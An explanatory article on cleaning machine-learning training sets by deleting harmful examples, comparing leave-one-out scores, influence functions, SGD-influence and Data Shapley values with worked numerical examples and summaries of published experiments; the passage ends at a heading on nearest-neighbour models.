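# Removing harmful training examples to improve model accuracy: leave-one-out and Shapley-based scores compared

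## What does it mean to clean a training set by deleting examples?

Data cleansing means deleting training examples that make a machine-learning model worse and then retraining the model on the rest, without changing the learning algorithm. People can also repair a bad example, for instance by looking up its correct label, but *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2024) points out that reliable repair takes human labour. Deletion can run without anyone inspecting the data, but it also removes any useful information in the deleted example.

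In supervised learning, a learning algorithm receives examples that each pair an input with its output, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it, or a patient's medical history with a later diagnosis. It returns a model that predicts outputs for new inputs. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) lists three ingredients in this procedure: the training data, the learning algorithm and a performance metric. The metric gives the model a numerical score, such as the share of its predictions that are correct.

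### Training, validation and test sets

A model can score well on its own training examples by memorising them, so developers measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen. Data cleansing needs two separate sets of these. Developers use the validation set to score the training examples and choose how many to delete, and they use the test set only for the final measurement. "Held-out accuracy" means accuracy on the test set. *Thresholding Data Shapley for Data Cleansing Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (Namba, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2024) divides four datasets this way. (Data Shapley is a score that averages an example's effect over many subsets of the training data.) The experiment on small pictures of clothing used 1,000 examples in each of the three sets, and the breast-cancer experiment used 150 for training, 150 for validation and 269 for testing.

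The test set has to stay out of every earlier step so that it gives a valid accuracy estimate. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that such an estimate is valid when the model is independent of the examples used to measure it. Cleansing makes the model depend on the validation set. Suppose a deletion corrects four validation mistakes, two because the model really improved and two by luck. All four raise validation accuracy equally, and over hundreds of deletions the lucky gains add up. The paper also describes a simulation by Freedman in which an analyst picks the variables that look significant, fits a regression to them on the same data, and finds significant relationships where none exist.

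According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), each decision that depends on an evaluation set carries information from that set into the model. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls the gradual form of this leakage test-set erosion, and advises developers to lock the test set and get a new one if they have reused it.

It is less clear how much damage reusing a validation set does in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public rankings, which entrants could consult repeatedly, with final rankings on a separate test set in more than a hundred contests on the competition site Kaggle, and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting. But cleansing uses its validation set much more heavily than a contestant uses a leaderboard, because it has to judge every training example. In one experiment by Namba and colleagues, a decision tree had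 a larger gap between validation and test error after deletions based on ordinary Shapley scores than after deletions based on other scoring methods, which they attributed to overfitting the validation set.

The word "test" can be misleading in older papers. Ghorbani and Zou, for example, call the data used to score the training examples "test" data. An improvement on that data is a validation result, and a fair test of it needs a separate dataset.

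### The utility of a subset

D is the full training set and S is any subset of it. The utility V(S) is the validation performance of a model trained on S alone, with the training algorithm and its settings fixed. For classification, *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines V(S) as the model's validation accuracy. For regression, where the metric is an error, Namba and colleagues flip its sign so that a higher V is always better.

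Namba and colleagues look for a set R of training examples whose removal improves the model's performance, so that V(D without R) exceeds V(D). Hara, Nitanda and Maehara posed almost the same problem five years earlier in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019). The aim is better performance on new data. The search uses V as a proxy for that, and test-set performance is then used to check whether V was a good proxy.

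A small case from Wang and colleagues shows what V looks like when someone writes it out in full. Three clients hold training data, and the validation set draws equally on three sources, A, B and C. Clients 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B. Client 3 holds data from C. Treat each client as a single training example:

| Subset S | none | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
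| V(S) | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal contribution of an example to a subset is the change in V when that example is added. It depends on what else is in the subset. The same data from client 1 contribute 2/3 to an empty training set or to one that holds only client 3, but nothing to one that already holds client 2.

### What makes an example harmful

A harmful example is one whose deletion, alone or together with others, improves the model's performance. Mislabelled examples are the obvious candidates. Karlaš and colleagues mention medical images labelled with the wrong condition because a doctor misdiagnosed them. When Ghorbani and Zou ranked the examples in three datasets with known label errors by Shapley value, the mislabelled ones tended to rank near the bottom.

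Noise in the input can also make a training example less valuable. Ghorbani and Zou took 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish and added white noise to a tenth of them. As they added more noise, the average Shapley value of the noisy photographs fell relative to that of the clean ones.

A third source of harm is correct data from a different population. In the same paper, Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres by how much each contributed to a model that predicts colon cancer, trained on data from 3,180 people. The Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease in the population as a whole, but the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou offer the unusual population as a hypothesis for the negative value. The evidence supports little more than that, because one centre has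 far fewer patients than the whole pool, so a test there could easily miss a real difference.

Redundancy is a less obvious problem. Training usually minimises the average loss, or error, over all training examples, so a hundred near-copies of one picture have about a hundred times the weight of a single copy. Mostly the copies are just unnecessary. They do harm when they bias the model toward examples like themselves and the metric gives other kinds of example more weight than the training set does. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) list redundancy and imbalance alongside outliers, wrong labels and examples from another distribution as common defects of datasets.

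None of these defects makes an example harmful in itself. Ghorbani and Zou stress that an example's value depends on the algorithm, the metric and the rest of the training data. A patient record may be more valuable for a logistic regression than for a neural network, and its value should also change if the task changes from predicting whether someone will develop heart disease to predicting at what age. Karlaš and colleagues allow the metric to be a measure of fairness, and an example that improves accuracy could well hurt fairness. The value also depends on the validation data. When the model must work on a new kind of data, Ghorbani and Zou compute the values on that data, and some training examples that were useful for the old purpose may turn out to be harmful for the new one.

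A small change in the metric can determine whether a wrong label counts as harmful. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) studies a classifier that labels a new case by a vote among its neighbours, the most similar training examples. A "soft" utility gives partial credit for each neighbour with the right label, so a mislabelled neighbour lowers it directly. A "hard" utility measures only whether the vote comes out right, so a mislabelled neighbour does harm only if it changes the result. The paper recommends the soft version for finding label errors and the hard version for finding the examples whose correction most improves accuracy.

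A search for wrong labels and a search for harmful examples can find different examples. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), three detectors agreed on 7,598 suspect labels among 870,514 apps, under 1% of the data. Deleting suspects never raised the model's AUC (roughly the chance that it ranks an app of one class above an app of the other) above its baseline, and the largest loss was 0.0055. Flipping the suspect labels did no better. The study attributes these results to the small number of suspects and the useful information lost through deletion. It adds that the test labels came from the same collection process and contain the same errors, so even an untouched test set measured performance imperfectly.

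An outlier, an example that looks unlike the others, need not be harmful, because harm depends on how the model performs without the example. Hara and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They set aside 10,000 images for validation, trained a neural network on the rest, deleted the images that a given method ranked highest, and retrained, repeating this over 30 random splits. One of two standard outlier detectors tended to choose pictures with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which a person would probably have chosen too. Deleting the outliers from either detector brought no statistically significant improvement on the test set. Hara and colleagues' own method estimates how much each image's absence would change the validation loss. It chose less striking pictures, with confusing shapes or backgrounds, and deleting between 10 and 100 of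 them significantly lowered the error on both datasets.

### Cleansing and selection

Much of the published evidence on scoring examples concerns a related problem, data selection, where the goal is to find the set of k examples with the highest utility, for a k fixed in advance. Cleansing starts from the full training set and can stop after any number of deletions, including zero.

Cleaning a training set and selecting a smaller subset of it can call for opposite choices. Freese and Theunissen ranked training images by how hard they are for a neural network to fit, and deleted the easiest first, as is common in selection. With correct labels, they could delete about 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 with negligible loss of performance. When they replaced many of the labels with random ones, the same procedure failed badly, because wrongly labelled images are hard to fit and so were deleted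 last. Deleting the hardest images first removed the wrong labels early, and performance rose at first.

Selection also gets harder as the number of examples kept shrinks. In Freese and Theunissen's most extreme cuts, randomly chosen images gave better models than the images that either score ranked as most important, probably because examples that are redundant in a large set become necessary in a small one. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) searched for the best 5%, 10% and 15% of a dataset to keep. Each selection worked at its own size, but accuracy collapsed at slightly larger or smaller sizes. The best small set may not be contained in the best larger one, so no single ranking can give the best set at every size.

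These results apply only partly to cleansing. Wang and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether Shapley scores beat random choice, but the disagreement they describe is about selection. A method that fails to find the best 5% of a dataset can still find a few dozen wrong labels. The line between selection and cleansing is not sharp, however. In one of Namba and colleagues' experiments, a neural network trained on 1,000 records reached its lowest error after 100 to 250 deletions, up to a quarter of the data.

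### The size of the search

In principle, one could cleanse a training set without scores by training a model on every subset and keeping the subset with the highest utility. But n examples have 2ⁿ subsets, since each example is either in or out, and each subset needs its own training run. The 150 training examples in Namba and colleagues' breast-cancer experiment would require about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ runs. A computer that had trained a billion models every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10²⁷.

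Fixing the number of deletions still leaves too many subsets to try. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ways to delete exactly ten examples out of 150, and training a model for each would take about 37,000 years at a thousand models a second.

An exhaustive search would be unreliable as well as slow. Accuracy on 150 validation examples can take only 151 values, so many of the 10⁴⁵ subsets would have the same score, and many of the top-scoring subsets would rank there because they happen to suit those 150 examples.

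Practical methods score each example, delete the lowest-scoring ones and retrain. The leave-one-out score measures how the utility V changes when one example is removed from the full training set, and computing it for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs. Hara and colleagues considered one run per example demanding even at around 100 examples. The Shapley value averages an example's marginal contribution to V over all the orders in which the training set could be assembled. Calculating it exactly requires the utility of every subset, so methods for general models estimate it from a sample.

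Either way, n numbers replace the utilities of all 2ⁿ subsets, so some information is lost. In the three-client case above, all three clients have a Shapley value of 1/3, yet keeping clients 1 and 3 gives a utility of 1, while keeping clients 1 and 2 gives only 2/3.

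## How does leave-one-out scoring find harmful examples?

The leave-one-out (LOO) score of a training example z is the utility of the full training set minus the utility of the set without z:

LOO(z) = V(D) − V(D without z)

A negative score means that the model does better without z. To compute the scores exactly, a developer trains a model on all n examples and measures its utility V(D) on the validation set. Then, for each example, the developer trains a new model from scratch on the other n − 1 and measures its utility. At a minute per run, the n + 1 runs for 50,000 examples would take about 35 days.

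In the three-client case above, V(D) is 1. Without client 3, the utility falls to 2/3, so client 3 scores 1/3. Clients 1 and 2 both score 0 because they hold the same data.

Accuracy is a coarse utility for LOO scoring because deleting one example often changes no validation predictions. Researchers who estimate LOO scores for neural networks therefore tend to use the validation loss, which also varies with the model's confidence in each answer. If V is minus the loss, an example's LOO score is how much the validation loss rises when that example is deleted. A harmful example still has a negative score, because deleting it lowers the loss.

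### Linear regression

Statisticians studied the effect of deleting single observations decades before machine-learning researchers did. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trace the subject to work by R. Dennis Cook in 1977 and by Cook and Sanford Weisberg in 1980 and 1982. The early datasets were small; the 1980 paper used one with 24 observations.

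Linear regression predicts an output as a weighted sum of input features and picks the weights that minimise the squared error. For this model, the effect of a deletion follows exactly from the original fit:

β(−i) = β − (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Here β is the vector of weights fitted to all the data, and β(−i) is the vector fitted without example i. X is the table of inputs with one row per example, and xᵢ is the row for example i, written as a column. The residual eᵢ is the true output minus the predicted one. The leverage hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the input is far from the others. One fit therefore gives the LOO scores of all n examples.

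Suppose a training set has four examples with a single feature: (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 4). The first three lie on the line y = 2x, and the last has a wrong output. A line through the origin fitted to all four has a slope of 1.47. The validation set is one correct example, (5, 10), and V is minus the squared error on it.

| Deleted example | Residual | Leverage | Slope without it | LOO score |
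|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.53 | 0.03 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| (2, 4) | 1.07 | 0.13 | 1.38 | 2.36 |
| (3, 6) | 1.60 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 7.40 |
| (4, 4) | −1.87 | 0.53 | 2.00 | −7.11 |

Only the wrong example has a negative score. Its high leverage pulls the fitted line toward it, so its residual is only slightly larger in magnitude than that of the correct example (3, 6). The two would be hard to tell apart from their residuals alone.

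### Influence functions

Other models generally lack an exact formula of this kind, but a single Newton step from the fitted model can approximate the LOO result. The step treats the loss as a parabola and jumps to its new lowest point. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), statisticians have studied this approximation since at least 1981. Koh and Liang brought a simpler approximation, the influence function, to modern machine learning.

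Training chooses the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), where L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example zᵢ of a model with parameters θ. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters shift, and the influence function is the rate at which they do so when ε is zero:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) has one entry per parameter, which measures how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at θ̂, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The formula follows because the gradients of the training examples average to zero at the minimum. Extra weight ε on z adds ε∇L(z, θ̂) to that average, and the parameters move until the total is zero again. They move furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because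 the gradient changes slowly there.

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. Combining the resulting shift with the gradient of the validation loss, ∇L(val, θ̂), gives an estimated score:

LOO(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(val, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

For linear regression, the estimated shift in the weights is the exact formula without the divisor 1 − hᵢ. In the four-point example, it predicts a slope of 1.72 after deleting (4, 4), but the true slope is 2.00. The error is large because that point has a leverage of 0.53. With thousands of examples and few features, leverages are usually small and the two formulas nearly agree.

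The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, so for a neural network it is far too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹∇L(val, θ̂) once without forming H, using an iterative method that needs only products of H with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. The score of each training example is then an inner product of H⁻¹∇L(val, θ̂) with the example's gradient.

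The derivation assumes that θ̂ minimises the training loss and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, can meet these assumptions. Koh and Liang tested it on MNIST, with 55,000 training images, by deleting each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retraining. The changes in loss closely matched the predictions. Neural networks break the assumptions. For a small network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, Koh and Liang made H invertible by adding a constant to its diagonal, which is known as damping. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86, though they checked only the 100 most influential images and continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

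Koh and Liang also used the scores to find harmful examples they had created on purpose. They trained a model on about 20,000 records to predict whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the others, leaving three readmitted children and one who was not, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these test children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three readmitted children had strongly negative scores, and the fourth had a strongly positive one. The model's weights would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marks a patient as a child.

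### Tracing a deletion back through training

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Training starts from random parameters. Each step t takes a small batch Sₜ of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, by a distance that depends on the learning rate ηₜ. A full pass through the data is an epoch. Developers often stop before the loss reaches a minimum, so the trained model may not be at the optimum that Koh and Liang's derivation assumes.

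Hara and colleagues define the influence of example j by comparing the real training run with a hypothetical one that has the same starting parameters, batches and learning rates, but in which j contributes no gradient. The difference between the two sets of final parameters is the "SGD-influence" of j. Measuring it exactly would take an extra run per example, so they approximate it.

The runs with and without j are identical until the first step whose batch contains j. At that step, the run without j omits j's share of the update, which opens a gap of (ηₜ/|Sₜ|) g(j) between the two runs' parameters, where ηₜ is the learning rate, |Sₜ| is the batch size, and g(j) is the gradient of the loss on j at that step. Because their parameters differ, the two runs then compute gradients on the same batches that differ by roughly Hₜ times the gap, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss. Each step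 therefore multiplies the gap by roughly (I − ηₜHₜ), with I the identity matrix. Each time j appears in a later epoch, omitting it adds another term to the gap. The inner product of the final gap with u, the gradient of the validation loss at the final parameters, estimates how much the validation loss would have changed without j.

Following every example's gap forward would need a separate calculation for each one. Hara and colleagues get all the scores in one pass by working backward:

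1. During training, the algorithm stores the batch, the learning rate and the parameters at every step.
2. Starting from the last step, it adds (ηₜ/|Sₜ|) times the inner product of u and g(j) to the score of each example j in that step's batch.
3. It replaces u with u − ηₜHₜu and moves to the step before.

The backward pass needs only the product Hₜu, not the full matrix Hₜ. The method does not require a convex loss or a fitted optimum. Hara and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error, but for non-convex losses this bound can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it offers little assurance for long training runs.

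They therefore tested the accuracy directly on training sets of 200 examples, which were small enough to run the hypothetical training for every example. The table gives Kendall's tau averaged over 100 random samples. Tau is 1 when the estimated and true rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Data | Logistic regression: SGD-influence | Logistic regression: influence function | Small neural network: SGD-influence | Small neural network: influence function |
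|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20Newsgroups (text) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST (digits 1 and 7) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence was more accurate in every case, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the "true" influence is calculated from the hypothetical SGD run that the method approximates. Even with this advantage, its ranking was far from perfect for the neural network, which had only two layers of eight units.

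### The cleansing experiment

Hara and colleagues used these scores to choose the deletions from MNIST and CIFAR-10 described above. They trained for 20 epochs on 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Deleting 100 images, at most 0.25% of the training data, reduced the error on the 10,000 test images in 25 of 30 runs on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. Koh and Liang's influence function also produced a statistically significant but smaller improvement, and random deletion produced no statistically significant improvement.

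The gains were small in absolute terms. Hara and colleagues plot the error rates on axes that run from 0.7% to 1.1% for MNIST and from 15% to 19% for CIFAR-10. Any average improvement visible in these plots is therefore below 0.4 percentage points on MNIST, or 40 test images, and below 4 points on CIFAR-10.

In their main results, Hara and colleagues left the deleted images out of only the last of 20 epochs, whereas ordinary cleansing leaves them out of all training. They also tried leaving the images out of all 20 epochs and report that the error fell, but they don't distinguish between the two settings. A version of the scoring that traces back only the last epoch takes less computation and worked about as well as the full one.

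Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira (2021), in *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions*, repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. On MNIST, storing the parameters would have taken 38.64 GB for all 20 epochs, or 1.932 GB for the last epoch alone. They stored only the final parameters, which took 1.236 MB, and used them in place of the parameters from each training step. Both their version and the original raised test accuracy on both datasets, while random deletion brought no significant gain. On MNIST, accuracy peaked after 5,000 deletions, a tenth of the training set. The success of this crude shortcut suggests that cleansing does not need very accurate scores, at least on these two datasets.

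### How accurate the estimates turned out to be

Later tests of influence functions on neural networks were much less favourable than Koh and Liang's. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimates with the results of retraining for networks of increasing size. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 in one with 44,000, and 0.22 in the 50-layer network ResNet-50. The results also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped. In a tiny network trained on the Iris flower data, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

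Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found even weaker agreement. They deleted random training examples from MNIST and retrained five networks from their original starting parameters. The rank correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were between −0.08 and 0.12. Part of the difference from the earlier study is probably due to the test, since Basu and colleagues looked only at the 40 most influential examples and continued training from the fitted parameters. Retraining from the start is closer to what happens in data cleansing.

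Bae and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to three causes. A network trained from the start can reach a different minimum from one that continues from the fitted parameters. Damping keeps the estimate close to those parameters. Training also usually stops before the model converges, so retraining changes the model partly by fitting the remaining data better, which is unrelated to the deleted example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also identifies the starting point and incomplete convergence as two large sources of error.

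According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions approximate well a model that moves away from fitting the deleted example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. The rank correlations with that model were between 0.52 and 0.99. They argue that this quantity is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, which may be why influence functions could improve accuracy in the cleansing experiment despite estimating LOO scores poorly.

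Tracing a deletion through the training run has worked better, but it takes a lot of computation. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) describes SGD-influence as difficult to apply for this reason. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiate the model's output with respect to the weight of each training example, through every step of training. For plain SGD, this is the same derivative that Hara and colleagues' full backward pass computes, and MAGIC extends it to other training algorithms. When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, their predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so these figures describe one training run. To predict the average effect of a deletion over many runs, a developer would have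 to repeat the calculation with different random seeds.

### Why most scores are close to zero

Even an exact LOO score measures only the effect of deleting one example while all the others stay in place. On a large training set that effect is usually very small, because each of the n examples has only 1/n of the weight in the training loss. This is where the factor 1/n in the influence formula comes from. In linear regression the leverages add up to the number of weights, so a model with ten weights and 50,000 training examples has an average leverage of 0.0002.

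Redundancy shrinks the scores further, as it did for clients 1 and 2, and this applies to harmful examples too. When two identical pictures have the same wrong label, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so both can score near zero even if deleting both would help.

Basu and colleagues doubt that deleting one of the 1.2 million training images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, can significantly alter a model. When they trained their ImageNet model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of a single deletion. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a similar problem with a small network. Its outputs were noisy and nearly the same whichever example was missing, so the effect of a removal appeared only after averaging over many random seeds. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues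 (2026) note that researchers increasingly question leave-one-out scoring for this reason, and because it can miss the effects of groups of examples.

Extreme scores are more informative. In Basu and colleagues' small MNIST network, influence estimates agreed well with retraining for the 100 most influential images, but much less well for 100 images at the 30th percentile. A strongly negative score is therefore reasonable grounds for deleting an example, but the sign of a score near zero is weak evidence of whether the example is harmful.

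## How does Shapley-based scoring differ?

The Data Shapley value averages an example's marginal contribution over training sets of every size, from the empty set to the set of all other examples. A LOO score uses only the last of these sets. Harmful duplicates can therefore have LOO scores of zero but negative Shapley values, because many of the smaller sets contain no copies, and adding one to such a set can lower accuracy.

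Shapley-based scoring comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on cooperative games, in which players earn a joint reward and need to split it fairly. Ghorbani and Zou treated each training example as a player and the utility V as the reward. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019), Jia, Dao and colleagues considered how to pay people for their data. One of their motivating examples was a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records, a buyer pays to train a model on them, and the patients divide the money.

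### The definition

The Data Shapley value of an example z is

φ(z) = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {z}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of the training set that does not contain z. Here |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size that exclude z. The formula therefore averages z's marginal contribution at each subset size from 0 to n − 1, then averages those n numbers with equal weight.

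An equivalent formula uses orders instead of subsets:

φ(z) = (1/n!) Σ [V(P ∪ {z}) − V(P)]

Here the sum runs over all n! orderings of the training set, and P is the set of examples that come before z in a given ordering. The two formulas agree because the examples before z form a particular set S of size s in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orderings, which is a fraction 1/(n × C(n − 1, s)) of them.

### Two harmful duplicates

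Take a training set with a good example g and two identical harmful examples, a and b. The utilities are:

| Subset | none | g | a | b | a, b | g, a | g, b | g, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Three examples can arrive in six orders. Each row below lists what each example adds to the utility at the moment it arrives.

| Order of arrival | g | a | b |
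|---|---|---|---|
| g, a, b | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| g, b, a | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| a, g, b | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| a, b, g | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| b, g, a | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| b, a, g | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/3 | −1/15 | −1/15 |

The LOO scores of a and b are both zero, since deleting either one leaves the utility at 0.7, so a developer who trusted those scores would delete neither. Deleting every example with a negative Shapley value would remove both duplicates and raise the utility from 0.7 to 0.9.

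Duplication still moves the Shapley value closer to zero. If a had no duplicate, its value would be −0.15, more than twice as large in magnitude. With a hundred copies, each copy would have a value of about −0.001, which could easily be missed when estimating.

Similar effects appear on less artificial data. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* plots scores for a small two-dimensional dataset in which only three training examples have a nonzero LOO score. When every example is duplicated, all the LOO scores become zero, while most of the nonzero Shapley values stay nonzero. In Ghorbani and Zou's three datasets with known label errors, ranking examples by Shapley value uncovered the errors in fewer inspections than ranking them by LOO score. LOO scores worked reasonably well with a logistic regression on flower photographs, but were about as good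 as random inspection with a spam filter and with a small neural network for clothing pictures. Redundancy may not be the only reason LOO scores did worse, since accuracy is a coarse utility for LOO scoring.

### The fairness conditions

Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula from three conditions that they think a fair valuation should meet:

- An example that never changes the utility, whichever subset it joins, has a value of zero.
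- Two examples that make the same difference to every subset have the same value.
- When the utility is a sum of separate scores, such as one per validation example, an example's value is the sum of its values for each score.

They state that these conditions fix the formula up to a constant factor and that LOO scores violate them. Both statements are wrong as written, because LOO scores meet all three conditions. The Shapley value is unique only with a fourth condition, efficiency, which requires the values of all the examples to add up to V(D) − V(none). In the game above, the Shapley values add up to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, as efficiency requires, but the LOO scores add up to 0.3.

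Efficiency, the condition that singles out the Shapley value, requires the shares to add up to the whole. This makes sense for dividing a payment, but data cleansing has no payment to divide. Kwon and Zou (2021) point out in *Beta Shapley* that multiplying every value by the same positive constant breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the rescaled values are just as good for finding bad examples. Efficiency therefore has no bearing on whether the Shapley ranking is a good guide to deletion.

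### When the Shapley value misleads

Assigning credit fairly and choosing which examples to delete are different aims, as a game with two players shows. Let g be a batch of ordinary training data, which Ghorbani and Zou's definition allows as a single player, and let p be one correct example of a class that makes up 30% of the validation set. The utilities are V(none) = 0.5, V(g) = 0.8, V(p) = 0.3 and V(g, p) = 0.85. A model trained on p alone predicts that class for everything, so it is right 30% of the time. Adding p to g helps the model recognise the uncommon class.

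Adding training example p first lowers the utility by 0.2, while adding it second raises the utility by 0.05. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.075, and its leave-one-out score is +0.05. Deleting p would lower the utility from 0.85 to 0.8, which matches the leave-one-out score, so the Shapley value wrongly marks p as harmful in this case.

The negative value is defensible as a measure of p's credit, since training on p alone gives poor results. But a developer cleaning a dataset will never train on p alone. With 1,000 training examples, half the weight in the Shapley value goes to training sets with fewer than 500, and few developers would delete more than half their data. Small training sets help show which examples to remove only to the extent that an example has a similar effect in a small set and a nearly full one.

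Wang and colleagues generalized this point about data selection. They showed that without restrictions on the utility function, choosing data by Shapley value can be no better than choosing at random. They also identified a class of utility functions for which choosing by Shapley value is optimal. In this class, each example has a fixed number, and V(S) is an increasing function of the sum of the numbers in S. The game with p falls outside this class because p's number would have to be negative for V(p) to be below V(none), but positive for V(g, p) to be above V(g).

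### Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from a random sample of orders. Their main algorithm, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, works as follows:

1. It trains a model on all n examples and measures V(D).
2. It sets a performance tolerance by measuring how much V(D) varies when the validation set is resampled at random.
3. It puts the training examples in a random order and starts from V(none).
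4. It goes through the order one example at a time. If the current utility differs from V(D) by more than the tolerance, it adds the next example, trains a new model and records the change in utility. If the difference is within the tolerance, it records a change of zero without training anything.
5. It adds the recorded changes to each example's running average, then draws another order and repeats until the averages settle.

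The truncation rule in the fourth step relies on each new example usually mattering less as the training set grows. Once the utility comes within the tolerance of V(D), every later example in that order gets a contribution of zero. If an order of 1,000 examples reaches this point after 100, it needs about 100 training runs instead of 1,000.

The cost is still high. Jia and colleagues give a standard bound on the number of orders needed for every estimate to be within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ:

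T = (r² / 2ε²) ln(2n / δ)

Here r is the width of the range of possible marginal contributions, which is 2 for accuracy. For 1,000 examples, an error of 0.01 and a probability of 95%, T is about 212,000 orders, or up to 212 million training runs without truncation. An error of 0.01 would still be too large, because if accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over the whole training set, the average Shapley value is only 0.0004. The bound covers the worst case, and real marginal contributions vary much less, so developers run the algorithm until the averages stop moving and accept a rough ranking of the examples in the middle.

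Ghorbani and Zou checked the estimates against exact values on artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, which are small enough to try every subset, and found correlations between 0.984 and 0.995. For larger datasets, they could only compare truncated runs with untruncated ones. When they cut off every ordering after the first quarter of the examples, the values had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated values.

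Truncation has a drawback for cleansing because it replaces contributions to large training sets with zeros, and these contributions are the closest to the effect of a deletion. In the game with p, suppose the tolerance is 0.1. When g arrives first, the utility reaches 0.8, which is within 0.1 of V(D), so the algorithm records zero for p instead of +0.05. The estimate for p becomes −0.1, which is further than the exact Shapley value of −0.075 from p's contribution to the full set, +0.05. The rule can also fail on very dirty data, where a mostly clean subset can reach a higher utility than the full set. If the utility comes close to V(D) while it is still rising, the algorithm stops training for the rest of that order.

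Ghorbani and Zou also propose Gradient Shapley, which needs less computation and works for models that learn by gradient descent. For each order of the training examples, it trains one model in a single pass, updating the parameters on one example at a time. It credits each example with the change in performance after that example's update. The correlation with the truncated Monte Carlo values was 0.9 or more for logistic regression on artificial data, but 0.62 for the clothing pictures and 0.57 for the flower photographs.

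*A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists other shortcuts, including several sampling schemes besides random orders and methods that train a separate model to predict the values. Cleansing also doesn't require an accurate value for every example, and Namba and colleagues' method saves time by looking only for examples whose value is below a threshold.

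### Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

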